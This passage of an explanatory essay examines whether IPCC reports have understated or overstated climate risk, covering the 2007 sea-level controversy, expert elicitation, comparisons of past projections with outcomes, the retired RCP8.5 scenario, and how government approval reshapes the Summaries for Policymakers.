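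The criticism turned to consensus itself in September 2007, when Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued in *The Limits of Consensus* that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement had drawn attention to expected outcomes, and that the published numbers then became fixed in policymakers' minds. They wrote that consensus had been useful while governments still doubted the basic science, but that governments now accepted it and also needed to understand the extreme possibilities that consensus might exclude. Oppenheimer told Peck (2007), a reporter for the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*, that panels which fall back on what everybody accepts will leave out the disputed parts, where the largest changes might be found.

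Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the physical science group, replied in January 2008 with Alley and other colleagues in a letter, *A closer look at the IPCC report*. They accused the critics of making misleading statements, including the claim that a premature drive for consensus had led the group to understate the risk. They pointed to the passages in the summary that stated the gap openly. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that a number in a prominent table has far more influence than a qualification in the text, and that people were quoting the maximum of 59 centimetres without any qualification.

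Solomon and her colleagues were right that anyone who read the whole summary would have learned what was missing, but the critics had a good point about readers who did not. Hansen had seen many news stories about "reduced" forecasts of sea-level rise, and Oppenheimer told Peck that the Danish writer Bjørn Lomborg was using the range to argue that the problem was minor. Neither side measured how many readers overlooked the caveat. But the table encouraged comparison with the 2001 report, which had projected a rise of 0.09 to 0.88 metres, so the top of the range appeared to have fallen by almost a third just as the news from the ice sheets was getting worse.

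### What the 2013 and 2021 reports did differently

Later IPCC reports included the ice loss that the 2007 report had left out. The table shows the full range across emissions scenarios in each report. The comparison is rough because the starting years differ and the 2007 figures stop in the 2090s.

| Report | Projected rise by 2100 | Treatment of faster Antarctic ice flow |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 | 0.09 to 0.88 m | Left out of the range |
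| 2007 | 0.18 to 0.59 m | Held at the 1993–2003 rate |
| 2013 | 0.28 to 0.98 m | Included, with the same estimate for every emissions scenario |
| 2021 | 0.28 to 1.01 m | Included, with a separate line for much faster loss |

The 2013 report used better models and more observations, and it relied more on expert judgement. Oppenheimer and colleagues attribute an increase of about 60% in the projected rise to these changes. Its ranges were also newly defined as "likely", which in IPCC vocabulary means at least a two-in-three chance that the true value lies inside, leaving up to a one-in-three chance that it lies outside. The report gave no projection for values outside the ranges, only a sentence saying that if parts of the Antarctic ice sheet that rest below sea level began to collapse, the extra rise this century would probably not exceed several tenths of a metre.

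The 2021 report addressed the unlikely but extreme end of the sea-level range separately. For very high emissions, it gave a likely range of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It also stated that a rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out", and labelled this statement "low confidence" because ice-sheet behaviour is so uncertain. A dashed line on the main sea-level chart shows the same outcome. The IPCC calls it a low-likelihood, high-impact outcome, meaning one that is improbable, or that can't be assigned a probability, but is too damaging to leave out.

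This was close to what the critics had asked for in 2007. It addressed their point about tables and caveats, because the extreme case now had a number and a place on the chart. The consensus rule had not changed, and governments approved the sentence and the chart line by line. The two were easier to agree on than a single range, since a sceptic who considered a two-metre rise very improbable could still accept that nobody had ruled it out.

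### Asking experts one at a time

If the need for agreement had shortened the tail, experts questioned individually should report a longer one. Two studies allow a comparison. In the first, published in 2013, Jonathan Bamber and Willy Aspinall asked 14 experts how fast each ice sheet would be raising sea level in 2100. Their combined answers gave a broader range for Antarctica than the IPCC's 2013 report, according to *Evolving Understanding of Antarctic Ice-Sheet Physics and Ambiguity in Probabilistic Sea-Level Projections* (Kopp, DeConto and colleagues, 2017).

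Bamber, Oppenheimer and colleagues repeated the exercise on a larger scale in *Ice sheet contributions to future sea-level rise from structured expert judgment* (2019). Twenty-two specialists discussed the evidence at two workshops, one in the United States and one in Britain. Each then gave low, middle and high estimates of what the ice sheets would add to sea level, without having to agree with the others. The specialists also answered test questions from their field to which the organisers knew the answers, and the organisers gave more weight to those whose ranges proved accurate and informative.

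| Warming by 2100 | Median ice-sheet contribution | 95th percentile | Total sea-level rise, 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 0.26 m | 0.81 m | 0.36 to 1.26 m |
| 5°C | 0.51 m | 1.78 m | 0.62 to 2.38 m |

The top of the last range is more than twice the IPCC's 2013 maximum of 0.98 metres, but a 90% range is by definition wider than the IPCC's "likely" range, which covers a two-in-three probability. The experts' likely range for 5°C of warming was 0.79 to 1.74 metres, against 0.52 to 0.98 metres for the IPCC's highest scenario. That difference is smaller but still considerable, especially at the upper end.

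It is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the consensus rule. The 2019 experts considered a somewhat warmer world and had six more years of research to draw on. They were also different people from the IPCC authors, and some had far more influence than others because of the test questions. The 2013 comparison is closer in time but still involves different people and a different question. A clean test would put the same experts through both procedures, and neither study did that.

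Published consensus figures can also influence other estimates. For their 2014 sea-level projections, Robert Kopp and colleagues rescaled the 14 experts' wide ranges to match the IPCC's likely ranges. Close agreement between an outside projection and the IPCC's is therefore not always independent support.

Longer tails are not necessarily more accurate either. Kopp and colleagues (2017) used a new model in which meltwater splits the floating ice shelves and the tall ice cliffs left behind collapse under their own weight. This raised their median projection of sea-level rise under high emissions from 0.79 to 1.46 metres. Nobody has observed such a collapse across a wide Antarctic glacier, and Mathieu Morlighem and colleagues (2024) found in simulations that the cliffs of Thwaites Glacier, one of the largest in West Antarctica, would probably not fail this way this century.

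More recent observations are less reassuring. Naomi Ochwat and colleagues (2025), in *Record grounded glacier retreat caused by an ice plain calving process*, reported that the Hektoria Glacier on the Antarctic Peninsula lost about eight kilometres of ice in two months at the end of 2022. They believe the ice was resting on the seabed, which would make this the fastest retreat of such ice on record. Some glaciologists think it was already afloat, in which case its loss would matter much less. Stokes and colleagues calculate that the ice sheets now lose about four times as much ice each year as in the 1990s, and that even today's warming, if it lasts, would probably raise sea level by several metres over the coming centuries.

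### Missing models or the need to agree?

The 2007 report gave no best estimate for the acceleration of the ice because there were no usable models. The IPCC could have produced a figure without a model, but earlier attempts were not encouraging. In 1983 the US Environmental Protection Agency projected a sea-level rise of 1.4 to 2.2 metres by 2100, partly by assuming that melting ice would contribute either as much as the expansion of warming water or twice as much. Even the 2021 report placed a rise of that size outside its likely range.

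But missing models do not explain why the authors published a range that excluded the acceleration, because two of the options they rejected, the set of rough estimates and the "minimum" label, did not depend on a reliable model of ice flow. O'Reilly, Brysse and colleagues (2011), in *Characterizing uncertainty in expert assessments*, found that scientists assessing damage to the ozone layer had developed new ways to summarise very uncertain outcomes when they lacked viable models, while those assessing West Antarctica had made little progress in doing so.

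In its part of the 2007 assessment, the IPCC's impacts group stated with "medium confidence" that warming of 1 to 4°C would cause at least partial loss of the Greenland ice sheet, and possibly of the West Antarctic one, adding four to six metres or more to sea level over centuries to millennia. The group relied on much of the same research and worked under the same consensus rule. Its statement was easier to accept because it covered a much longer period and both ice sheets together, but the rule did not force a panel in this position to leave the number out.

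In *Discerning Experts*, Oppenheimer and colleagues nevertheless see a "least common denominator" throughout the history of these assessments. They accept that experts in another case could as easily agree on the more worrying view. Here, nearly every expert agreed that West Antarctica would lose most of its ice in the very long run with enough warming, but they did not agree that this could happen soon, so the view they shared was the less worrying one.

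That account fits the text of the reports and does not require anyone to have felt pressure. It fits the 2007 decision less well than the earlier ones, because by then the experts no longer agreed that the ice sheets would stay stable through the century, and the authors said so. No one has identified a holdout among them, and Alley's account suggests that many of them strictly applied the same standard of evidence. The consensus rule probably contributed by making it easier to publish the parts everyone could calculate than to agree on how to present the disputed part. The low range also required a separate decision to print those parts as a total for 2100.

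## Have IPCC projections turned out too cautious?

The 2007 ice-sheet estimate is a single case, and showing a directional bias requires a pattern. The IPCC has issued projections since 1990, so many can now be compared with measurements. Its temperature projections have mostly been accurate. Its 2001 and 2007 reports understated sea-level rise, and the models behind the 2007 report understated the loss of Arctic summer ice. But the 1990 report overstated both warming and sea-level rise, and some later statements were also too alarming.

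### The 2013 review

Brysse and colleagues proposed that scientists err on the side of least drama. To show that IPCC projections had been too cautious, they reviewed four earlier comparisons of the projections with measurements, all from 2007 to 2009.

The first comparison was a one-page paper by the oceanographer Stefan Rahmstorf and colleagues. In 2001 the IPCC had projected that the sea would rise by less than 2 mm a year, but satellites measured 3.3 mm a year between 1993 and 2006. The temperature rose by 0.33°C in the 16 years after 1990, in the upper part of the projected range. Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist and frequent critic of climate research, then extended the comparison to the other IPCC reports and got a more mixed result. The sea had risen more slowly than the 1990 report projected, but faster than the next two reports projected. The 1990 report had also projected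 too much warming, while later temperature projections, taken together, matched the measurements.

A committee of the US National Research Council concluded in 2009 that IPCC projections "may have been too conservative" on emissions, temperature and sea level. *The Copenhagen Diagnosis*, published the same year by an international group of scientists, reported that sea-level rise was about 80% above past projections and that Arctic summer ice was shrinking much faster than in any model used for the IPCC's 2007 report.

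Brysse and colleagues concluded that the IPCC had understated climate change more often than it had overstated it, which they attributed mainly to the professional norms of science. They noted exceptions, including the 1990 report. Their four comparisons are not fully independent, because they all covered much the same years. Brysse and colleagues also describe *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* as the work of a different group from Rahmstorf's, but Rahmstorf and the climatologist Richard Somerville co-wrote both studies.

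The table adds later evidence to theirs.

| IPCC report | Projection or claim | Outcome so far | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sea level, 1990 | About 5 cm per decade to 2030 | About 3 cm per decade | Overstated |
| Sea level, 1996 | Almost 8 cm in 30 years | 9 cm | Accurate in total, too low for ice sheets |
| Sea level, 2001 | Under 2 mm a year | 2.6 to 3.3 mm a year, 1993–2006 | Understated |
| Sea level, 2007 | 18 to 59 cm by the 2090s | On course for the upper half at least | Probably understated |
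| Temperature, 1990 | 0.3°C per decade | About 0.2°C per decade | Overstated, mainly because of assumed emissions |
| Temperature, 1996 and 2001 | Slower warming than in 1990 | In line with projections | Accurate |
| Arctic summer ice, 2007 | Gradual decline | Much faster decline to 2012, no new record from 2013 to 2025 | Understated, though the gap has narrowed |
| Intense hurricanes, 2007 | Increase "likely" | Too early to tell, but close to an outside expert group's view | No bias shown |
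| Himalayan glaciers, 2007 | Gone by 2035 | Most of the ice will remain | Overstated |
| Highest emissions scenario, 2013 and 2021 | 4.3 to 4.4°C of warming by 2081–2100 | Emissions far below this path | Overstated if read as a forecast |

### Sea level

In 1990 the IPCC projected that, without new controls on emissions, the sea would rise by about 20 cm by 2030, or 5 cm per decade, and by an average of about 6 cm per decade over the coming century. The sea has since risen by about 3 cm per decade.

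The second report, published in 1996, did much better. In 2025, Torbjörn Törnqvist and colleagues compared one of its projections with 30 years of satellite measurements. Tulane, Törnqvist's own university, reported in *Study finds sea-level projections from the 1990s were spot on* that the IPCC had projected a rise of almost 8 cm and the sea rose by 9 cm. But the IPCC underestimated the ice sheets' contribution by more than 2 cm. Since the total was only about 1 cm too low, the IPCC must have overestimated the other contributions by about 1 cm in all. The projection was close partly because these errors offset each other, and the error on ice was in the direction that critics of the 2007 report would expect.

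The 2001 projection was too low, though by less than Rahmstorf and his colleagues thought. Tulane University puts the average sea-level rise since the early 1990s at an eighth of an inch, or 3.2 mm, a year, and reports that NASA researchers found in 2024 that the rate had doubled over that period. If it doubled steadily, it went from about 2.1 to 4.2 mm a year and averaged roughly 2.6 mm from 1993 to 2006. The older figure of 3.3 mm was higher mainly because the first satellite's instrument had drifted and exaggerated the rise during the 1990s, an error researchers later corrected. Using 2.6 mm reduces the gap between the observed rise and the projection from more than 50% to about 30%.

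The 2007 range extends to the 2090s, so nobody can check it yet. But if the sea kept rising at 4.2 mm a year, without further acceleration, it would be about 40 cm above its 1990 level by the mid-2090s, slightly above the midpoint of the range. Church (2013), who helped lead the sea-level chapter of the 2001 report, wrote that the observed rise over recent decades was larger than projected in both the 2001 and 2007 reports.

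In *Evolution of 21st Century Sea-level Rise Projections* (2018), Garner, Weiss and colleagues compiled 74 studies published since 1983. For high emissions, most of the studies' upper estimates exceeded the IPCC's. Garner and colleagues conclude that the IPCC has tended towards caution, and they list the need for consensus among many authors as one possible reason.

Part of the difference comes from the IPCC's narrower "likely" range, which in 2013 stopped at about the 83rd percentile, while many of the studies report the 95th.

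Sea-level projections outside the IPCC fell too. Among studies that gave several estimates, Garner and colleagues found that the upper ones ran from 1.3 to 1.8 metres in the 1980s and from 0.6 to 0.9 metres by 2007, then spread out to between 0.5 and 2.5 metres after 2013. They found no new global projections between the IPCC's 2001 and 2007 reports. The 2007 report therefore had no recent set of higher published totals to leave out, although it did leave out faster ice flow because IPCC scientists could not agree on how to estimate it.

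### Temperature

A temperature projection can be wrong because people emit more or less than assumed, or because the climate responds more or less strongly than the model does. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather, Drake and colleagues, 2020) separates these two errors in 17 projections, 14 from papers published between 1970 and 1993 and three from the IPCC's first three reports.

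The first test compared projected and measured warming directly. A projection passed if its trend did not differ significantly from the measured trend at the 95% level. Ten passed, including all three of the IPCC's. Of the others, four projected too much warming and three too little.

Then they allowed for wrong assumptions about emissions. Scientists measure the effect of greenhouse gases and other pollutants on the Earth's energy balance in watts per square metre, and call it forcing. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air produces about 3.7 watts per square metre. For each projection, and for the real climate, they calculated:

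implied warming from doubled CO₂ = 3.7 × (change in temperature ÷ change in human-caused forcing)

A model with the right physics should match the real climate on this measure even if its emissions assumptions were wrong. Fourteen of the 17 projections matched, and Hausfather and colleagues found no sign that the models systematically overestimated or underestimated warming.

The 1990 report projected about 0.3°C of warming per decade, but it assumed that forcing would grow 55% faster than it did. Correcting for this by dividing 0.3 by 1.55 gives 0.19°C per decade, the rate that *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* reported for the 25 years before 2009. The Concord Monitor, a New Hampshire newspaper, wrote that the 0.3°C estimate "has held up remarkably well". That is a fair description of the report's physics, but the projected warming was about 50% faster than the warming that followed. The report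 passed the direct test only because natural swings in temperature leave a wide margin of error.

Checks on newer models are also mostly favourable. RealClimate, a site run by climate scientists, updated its running comparison in January 2026 and describes the long-term trends in the models used for the 2013 report as "a good fit" to measured temperatures. According to Skeptical Science's *Comparing climate models with observations*, earlier generations of models reproduce the warming since 1970 better than the latest one, which includes some "hot models" that respond more strongly to carbon dioxide than the IPCC considers likely. For its 2021 report, the IPCC did not adopt the latest models' results directly, but used past warming and other evidence to narrow the range of projected warming, which lowered the top end. The panel was probably right to tone down the most alarming numbers in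 this case.

More recent warming appears to have been faster than the IPCC projected in 2007, when it expected about 0.2°C per decade for the following two decades. Climate Change Tracker's *Progress of Global Climate Change 2025* estimates that human-caused warming ran at about 0.27°C per decade between 2016 and 2025. Ten years is a short period for judging a trend, but if this rate lasts, the 2007 projection will have been accurate for its first decade and too low for its second.

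### Arctic ice, hurricanes and permafrost

Apart from sea level, Arctic sea ice is the clearest case of understatement in the review by Brysse and colleagues. In September 2007, the ice shrank to a record low, below the worst case projected by the models the IPCC assessed that year. It recovered slightly, then set another record low in 2012, shortly before the review came out.

Every September minimum in Arctic sea ice from 2013 to 2025 was above the 2012 record low, while the models projected a continuing decline, so the measurements and projections have moved closer together. The models still did not reproduce how fast ice could disappear over a few years. Natural variation in winds and ocean currents may explain much of that rapid loss and of the pause that followed.

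For hurricanes, Brysse and colleagues had no clear outcome to check, so they compared the IPCC with another set of experts. In 2007 the IPCC judged it "likely" that intense tropical storms had become more active in some regions since 1970, "more likely than not" that people had contributed, and likely that activity would increase further. In 2010 ten specialists with a wide range of opinions agreed that storms would probably become stronger on average, but they were less sure that the most intense storms would become more frequent, and they would not say whether past changes exceeded natural variation. In its 2012 special report the IPCC was also more cautious than it had been in 2007, and had "low confidence" in a human contribution.

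On this subject the IPCC was slightly bolder than an independent group of ten specialists. The comparison can't show that either group was right, and if all climate scientists tend to be cautious, the specialists were too.

As of 2009, none of the IPCC's projections included the further warming caused by carbon escaping from thawing permafrost, the frozen ground of the far north. Permafrost contains an estimated 1,672 billion tonnes of carbon, more than twice as much as the air, and some of it will escape as the ground thaws. Leaving this out could only make the projections too low. The size of the error depends on how quickly the carbon escapes, and the temperature record so far does not show a large error from this source.

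### The Himalayan glacier error

The IPCC's best-known mistake made the danger look far greater than it was. In its 2007 report on impacts, the chapter on Asia stated that the likelihood of the Himalayan glaciers disappearing by 2035 was "very high" if the Earth kept warming at the current rate. It cited a 2005 report by the campaigning organisation WWF, which relied on a 1999 magazine article about one glaciologist's prediction. The chapter may also have repeated an earlier confusion of 2035 with 2350, the year by which a 1996 study expected most glacier ice outside the polar regions to be gone.

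In January 2010 the IPCC's leaders expressed regret for "poorly substantiated" estimates of how quickly Himalayan glaciers would disappear. A regional assessment in 2019 projected that the glaciers of the Himalaya and neighbouring ranges would lose about a third of their ice by 2100 even if the world limited warming to 1.5°C.

Reviewers questioned the passage before publication, but the chapter's authors left it in. Neither the Summary for Policymakers nor the physical science group's report contained the date. A consensus rule does little to prevent such errors, because members can object only to sentences they have read and know to be wrong, and few glaciologists worked on the Asia chapter. The error does not fit the hypothesis of least drama, but it came from careless sourcing in a single paragraph, so we can learn little from it about how panels weigh good evidence.

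### The retired emissions scenario

In 2026 a change in the scenarios that climate modellers use gave critics a new reason to accuse the IPCC of exaggeration. The IPCC's 2013 report used a scenario called RCP8.5, in which the world made no effort to limit emissions and used about five times as much coal by 2100. The best estimate of warming under that scenario was 4.3°C by the last two decades of the century. In the 2021 report, the estimate under an updated version, SSP5-8.5, was 4.4°C.

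The scenario's designers chose it in 2011 to represent roughly the 90th percentile of the no-policy scenarios then available, according to McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather (2026) in *Factcheck*. Emissions stayed close to it until the early 2010s, when their growth slowed. Over the past decade they have been closer to a medium scenario.

In *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*, published in April 2026, Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues set out the scenarios that will feed into the IPCC's next assessment. They wrote that the old top level of emissions had "become implausible" because of falling renewable energy costs, new climate policies and recent emission trends, though they acknowledged that plausibility is a subjective judgment. In *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, Hausfather (2026) calculated that the highest new scenario has about half the carbon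 dioxide emissions of SSP5-8.5 between 2024 and 2100. That scenario leads to 3.3°C of warming in 2100, compared with 4.6 to 4.9°C for the highest scenarios of the three previous generations.

President Trump claimed that the United Nations' top climate committee had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC replied on 20 May that it had not produced the paper and did not own the scenarios it had assessed. *Right-wing media are using an IPCC climate scenario revision*, a report by the left-leaning watchdog Media Matters, quotes Pielke, whose 2008 comparison had found errors in both directions, as arguing that research and policy based on the scenario stood on "a foundation of sand".

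In *On the death of RCP8.5*, Hausfather, Peters and Forster (2026) estimate how much of the drop in projected warming reflects past exaggeration. RCP8.5 leads to about 1.7°C more warming in 2100 than the new scenario based on current policies. The average no-policy scenario in the older literature led to about 3.5°C, only 0.7°C more than current policies do. They credit that 0.7°C to real progress in technology and policy. They attribute the remaining 1°C to the difference between a worst case and an average one, and think the world was probably never heading for the worst case. They stress that this split is rough, because nobody can know what emissions would have been without the progress.

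The IPCC presented RCP8.5 as a scenario rather than a forecast, alongside several lower scenarios, and gave no probability for any of them. Many other researchers described it as "business as usual". However, critics of the 2007 sea-level range had argued that a prominent number influences readers more than the caveat next to it, which also applies here. A reader who saw 4.3°C at the top of a chart, without a probability, could easily have taken it for the likely result of doing nothing.

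The low-emission scenarios have also proved too optimistic. The most ambitious one in the 2021 report assumed that emissions would start falling steeply around 2020, but they did not. Hausfather notes that warming in the lowest scenario of the new set peaks at about 1.8°C before falling back towards 1.5°C. Its designers consider some overshoot of 1.5°C unavoidable.

The IPCC's highest sea-level figures, the 2013 maximum of 0.98 metres and the 2021 warning of a rise approaching two metres, also assumed the very high emissions of the retired scenario. If the IPCC overstated future warming but understated how strongly ice sheets respond to it, the two errors would partly cancel, and sea level at the end of the century could be close to a published figure.

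### How much a scorecard can show

If the IPCC had no bias, each outcome would be as likely to fall above its central estimate as below it. Five independent quantities would then all turn out worse than projected only once in 32 times, and a critic could fairly call that a pattern. But the quantities in the 2013 review are not independent. Ocean heat and ice-sheet loss both raise sea level, so the three are largely the same piece of evidence. One of the review's examples is a corrected estimate of the past rather than a projection. Scientists found that the upper ocean had absorbed 50% more heat between 1963 and 2003 than earlier calculations had indicated.

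The dates chosen can determine whether IPCC projections look too low or too high. Rahmstorf and his colleagues found that warming from 1990 to 2006 had reached the upper part of the projected range. But for 1998 to 2012, the IPCC's 2013 report found that 111 of 114 model runs showed more warming than was observed. Both periods were too short to test the projections well, since a single strong El Niño, a natural warming of the Pacific, can shift the trend. Hausfather and Drake's group left the 2007 report out of their main analysis because they had only ten years of data to test it with.

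Comparing actual emissions with the IPCC's scenarios causes a similar problem. *The Copenhagen Diagnosis* reported in 2009 that emissions were following the highest scenarios. Brysse and colleagues counted this towards the pattern of understatement, while noting that such scenarios are not meant to be reliable in the short term. By 2026 the critics were using the same kind of comparison to allege exaggeration. Neither comparison is much evidence of how well the scientists judged the climate, because emissions depend on economies and governments. If governments act on a warning, they can even help to make it wrong.

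People also tend to choose cases after they know the outcomes, so they can pick the 2007 ice record to show caution or the Himalayan glaciers to show alarmism. Brysse and colleagues accepted that their cases were a small share of all climate projections. A fairer test would list every projection in a report before checking any of them. The 2020 study of temperature models came closest, because it used fixed criteria to select its papers, and it found no systematic bias in either direction. Nobody has done the same for ice and sea level, where the evidence of understatement is strongest.

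Even a complete comparison of projections with outcomes would reveal little about how well the IPCC handled unlikely extremes. Suppose it had written in 2007 that the sea had a 5% chance of rising by two metres by 2100. A rise of half a metre would be consistent with that statement, but also with a report that never mentioned two metres. Critics of the 2007 report complained mainly that it left out extreme possibilities, so accurate central estimates do not answer their complaint. Researchers can test it only by comparing the reports with what their authors knew at the time.

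## Does government approval water down the IPCC's summaries?

Comparing projections with outcomes reveals little about the influence of governments, because scientists write the chapters that contain the projections. Governments approve the Summary for Policymakers, and any delegation can object to any sentence in it, which is the closest the IPCC comes to a unanimity rule. When the physical science group met in Stockholm in 2013, representatives of 116 governments debated its summary for four days and nights (IISD 2013). Some of these governments depend heavily on selling oil, so if the need for agreement weakens scientific statements anywhere, it should do so in these summaries.

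### What happened to eight drafts

*A multistage crucible of revision and approval shapes IPCC policymaker summaries* (Mach, Freeman and colleagues, 2016) compares the drafts that governments received for comment with the texts they approved. It covers all eight summaries from the 2007 and 2013–14 assessments. Six were for Working Group reports and two were for the Synthesis Reports, which combine the groups' findings. Every summary grew by 17% to 53%. The average length rose from 5,572 to 7,270 words in 2007 and from 8,309 to 10,518 in 2013–14.

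In six of the eight, revisers cut only 7 to 17 words for every 100 they added. They cut far more from the 2007 summary on impacts (47 words per 100 added) and the 2014 summary on cutting emissions (33), and both of those approval meetings were unusually tense. Mach and colleagues also tracked the passages most likely to cause trouble in 2013 and 2014:

| Passage | Words in the draft | Words approved | Change |
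|---|---|---|---|
| Observed rise in temperature | 132 | 217 | +64% |
| Slower warming since the late 1990s | 54 | 128 | +137% |
| Total carbon dioxide emissions and warming | 145 | 275 | +90% |
| Global economic impacts | 113 | 259 | +129% |
| International cooperation on cutting emissions | 677 | 233 | −66% |
| Synthesis Report box on "dangerous" climate change | 156 | 0 | Deleted |

Sensitive passages usually grew more than the rest of the text, but material was cut when governments could not agree. The 2014 summary on cutting emissions lost three figures, containing ten panels, that showed emissions for countries grouped by region or income. The subject alone did not decide the outcome. After long discussion, governments approved a box on dangerous climate change in the impacts summary, and that box grew by a third, but they later deleted a similar box from the Synthesis Report.

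A longer summary can still be weaker if the added words are caveats. Mach and her colleagues classified all 886 revisions to the 2014 impacts summary, giving each up to two purposes. Clarity, scientific rigour, explanation and fuller examples made up 58% of the purposes. Changing how heavily a statement was qualified made up 5%, or 6% among revisions made in the meeting itself. So delegates did not spend most of their effort on adding caveats.

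The classification records why a passage changed, but not whether the change made a risk sound larger or smaller. One of the researchers, Chris Field, had also co-chaired the Working Group that produced the summary, as Carnegie Science notes. The comparison starts with the draft that governments received, so it misses anything the IPCC authors had already toned down because they expected an objection.

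About two-thirds of the revisions came before the meeting, when the authors redrafted the text in response to written comments. Governments may therefore have more influence through written comments than at the meeting. Crippa and Bayer (2026) argue in *The Politics of National Ties in International Organization Reports* that authors who share a nationality with a commenting government have ties to it that can bias the result.

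The passage on slower warming shows that length is a poor guide to strength. Surface temperatures had risen relatively slowly for about 15 years, and opponents of climate policy had emphasized this. Additions to the passage made the slowdown look less important, though a longer discussion might look like a concession to those opponents. IISD's *Summary report, 23–26 September 2013* (2013) records that the United States, Belgium and others asked for a sentence explaining that such short trends depend heavily on the starting year. During the meeting, the authors calculated trends for a footnote, which showed warming of 0.13°C per decade from 1995, 0.14°C from 1996 and 0.07°C from 1997.

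### The carbon budget

The hardest argument in Stockholm was over the passage on total emissions. Lahn (2020), in *Changing climate change*, reconstructed the argument from drafts, review comments, meeting reports and interviews with scientists who took part. The passage was about the finding that warming rises almost in a straight line with the total carbon dioxide people have ever emitted. The line is nearly straight because two effects happen to roughly cancel. Each extra tonne in the air traps less heat than the one before, but as the oceans warm they absorb a smaller share of each new tonne, so more of it stays in the air.

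Any temperature limit therefore implies a fixed total of emissions, a "carbon budget", and emissions must fall to about zero when the budget runs out. Earlier IPCC reports had framed the problem as choosing a level at which to stabilise greenhouse gas concentrations, which left room for emissions to continue. The new finding raised the questions of who could use the rest of the budget and how much coal and oil would have to stay in the ground.

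China, Saudi Arabia and Brazil opposed the passage. One criticism was that a figure showing the straight line focused on carbon dioxide and ignored other greenhouse gases. The criticism was fair, but it did not make the problem look smaller, because warming from other gases reduces how much carbon dioxide can be emitted before temperatures reach a given level.

The authors had learned from review comments and rumours that some governments disliked the idea, so they had backed each sentence in the underlying chapter with many references. During the meeting they stayed in contact with colleagues elsewhere who could compile model results as delegates asked for them. The argument lasted into the early hours of the final day, and governments approved this part of the summary last. With a press conference already scheduled, the objectors gave in and accepted the passage with some additions. The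 final version was nearly twice as long as the draft passage.

The three large countries probably had less reason to hold out because doing so would have delayed the whole summary while the world's press waited. Deleting the finding would also have been conspicuous, since it remained in the chapter. They also faced authors who could answer each question with published evidence. A government can reject any sentence, but it has to give scientific reasons in front of those authors.

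A consensus rule lets governments block caveats as well as findings, as Saudi Arabia also found earlier in the week. The summary's main finding was that warming is "unequivocal" and many of the changes unprecedented. Saudi Arabia called this "alarmist" and asked for qualifications and a mention of the slowdown. More than a dozen governments defended the sentence, and after some discussion Saudi Arabia accepted it unchanged. It also wanted "scientific assumptions" added to the list of things the findings rest on. Brazil supported this, but four other governments objected and the group rejected it.

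The need for agreement even made the next report more demanding. For the 2014 Synthesis Report, the authors prepared a table of carbon budgets. Some developing countries wanted it to include figures for a limit of 1.5°C, on which there was little published research. According to Lahn, the authors feared that those countries would otherwise oppose the table, so they worked out numbers from models designed for higher limits. Governments approved the table without controversy, including a row that showed far more fossil carbon in the ground than the budgets allowed to be burned, and some of the scientists wondered whether Saudi Arabia had been paying attention.

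### Wording that did not survive

Governments have also succeeded in removing or blocking statements. During the sixth assessment, fossil-fuel producers lobbied against references to phasing out fossil fuels, as Hai (2025) describes in *The Global Politics of Scientific Consensus*. China suggested softer wording about coal and subsidies, while Saudi Arabia and India wanted the phrase removed. The approved summary on cutting emissions uses "phase-out" only once, about emissions-intensive facilities. In December 2023 the United Arab Emirates, which was chairing that year's climate negotiations, said there was "no science" behind the demand for a phase-out. A spokesperson said the presidency was quoting the science. Leaving the phrase out of the summary thus gave an argument to the governments that had wanted it removed.

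A similar dispute took place over the 2023 Synthesis Report. Finland wanted the summary to name fossil fuels as the root cause of climate change, but Saudi Arabia objected and the line stayed out, according to a journalist quoted in EcoWatch's *How National Negotiators Influenced the Final Text of the Latest IPCC*.

These cases are the best evidence that approval weakens the text. In each, the contested wording singled out particular countries or industries, as did the emissions figures deleted in 2014. The IPCC also aims to be relevant to policy without prescribing it, and a call to phase out fossil fuels comes close to a prescription. Removing that call weakened the summary as a guide to action but did not lower any estimate of warming or sea-level rise.

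Hai's data suggest this pattern is general. Hai collected 574 statements from six approval sessions between 2013 and 2022, and recorded which governments asked for changes to the draft and which defended it. The main division was between established industrial powers, such as the United States, and emerging ones, such as India. A country's voting record at the United Nations General Assembly explained 48% of the variation in positions, while its total emissions explained only 13%. Governments mostly argued about who should bear the burden.

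The large emitters were more likely to side with each other when the science was uncertain, which lets them weaken a statement together. When the science was well established, they tended to disagree about its implications. Hai calls the evidence suggestive, and it concerns which countries agreed rather than how the wording came out. If the pattern holds, approval is least likely to weaken the firmest findings and most likely to weaken statements about unlikely extremes, where the evidence is always thin.

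### Counting cautious words

Critics who think the summaries are too weak also point to their language. IPCC authors attach standard terms for confidence and likelihood to their findings. Confidence runs from "very low" to "very high" and reflects the evidence and how far it agrees. Likelihood expresses a probability, with "very likely" meaning at least 90%. Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, counted 3,191 of these terms in the 2013 physical science report.

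In the Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the 136 confidence terms were in the low to medium range. Of the 120 likelihood terms, 58% were "likely" or "unlikely", the weakest claims on the scale apart from those near even odds. The strongest terms, such as "virtually certain", made up at most 8% of the total in any part of the report. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues call this tone "remarkably conservative" and contrast it with the overwhelming agreement among scientists that people are changing the climate.

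Their figures do not suggest that governments were responsible. On a scale from 1 to 5, average confidence was 3.3 in the Summary for Policymakers and between 3.1 and 3.5 in every part of the report, including the chapters and the Technical Summary, which governments do not negotiate line by line. If delegates had systematically added doubt, the Summary for Policymakers should have scored lower than the rest. The comparison is imperfect, since authors choose their most important findings for the summary, and those might have started out more certain than average. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues attribute the tone to the IPCC's guidance for authors, the complexity of the research and the pressure of political attacks.

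Cautious wording also does not necessarily understate the evidence. A finding with a 70% chance of being right should be called "likely", and a stronger term would exaggerate it. The wording would understate the evidence only if findings labelled "likely" were right far more often than the label implies, and counting words cannot show that. The 3,191 terms also describe different claims. Scientists can be almost certain that people are warming the planet while having medium confidence in how rainfall will change in a particular region, so a panel that takes on more of the difficult questions will use more of the weaker terms.

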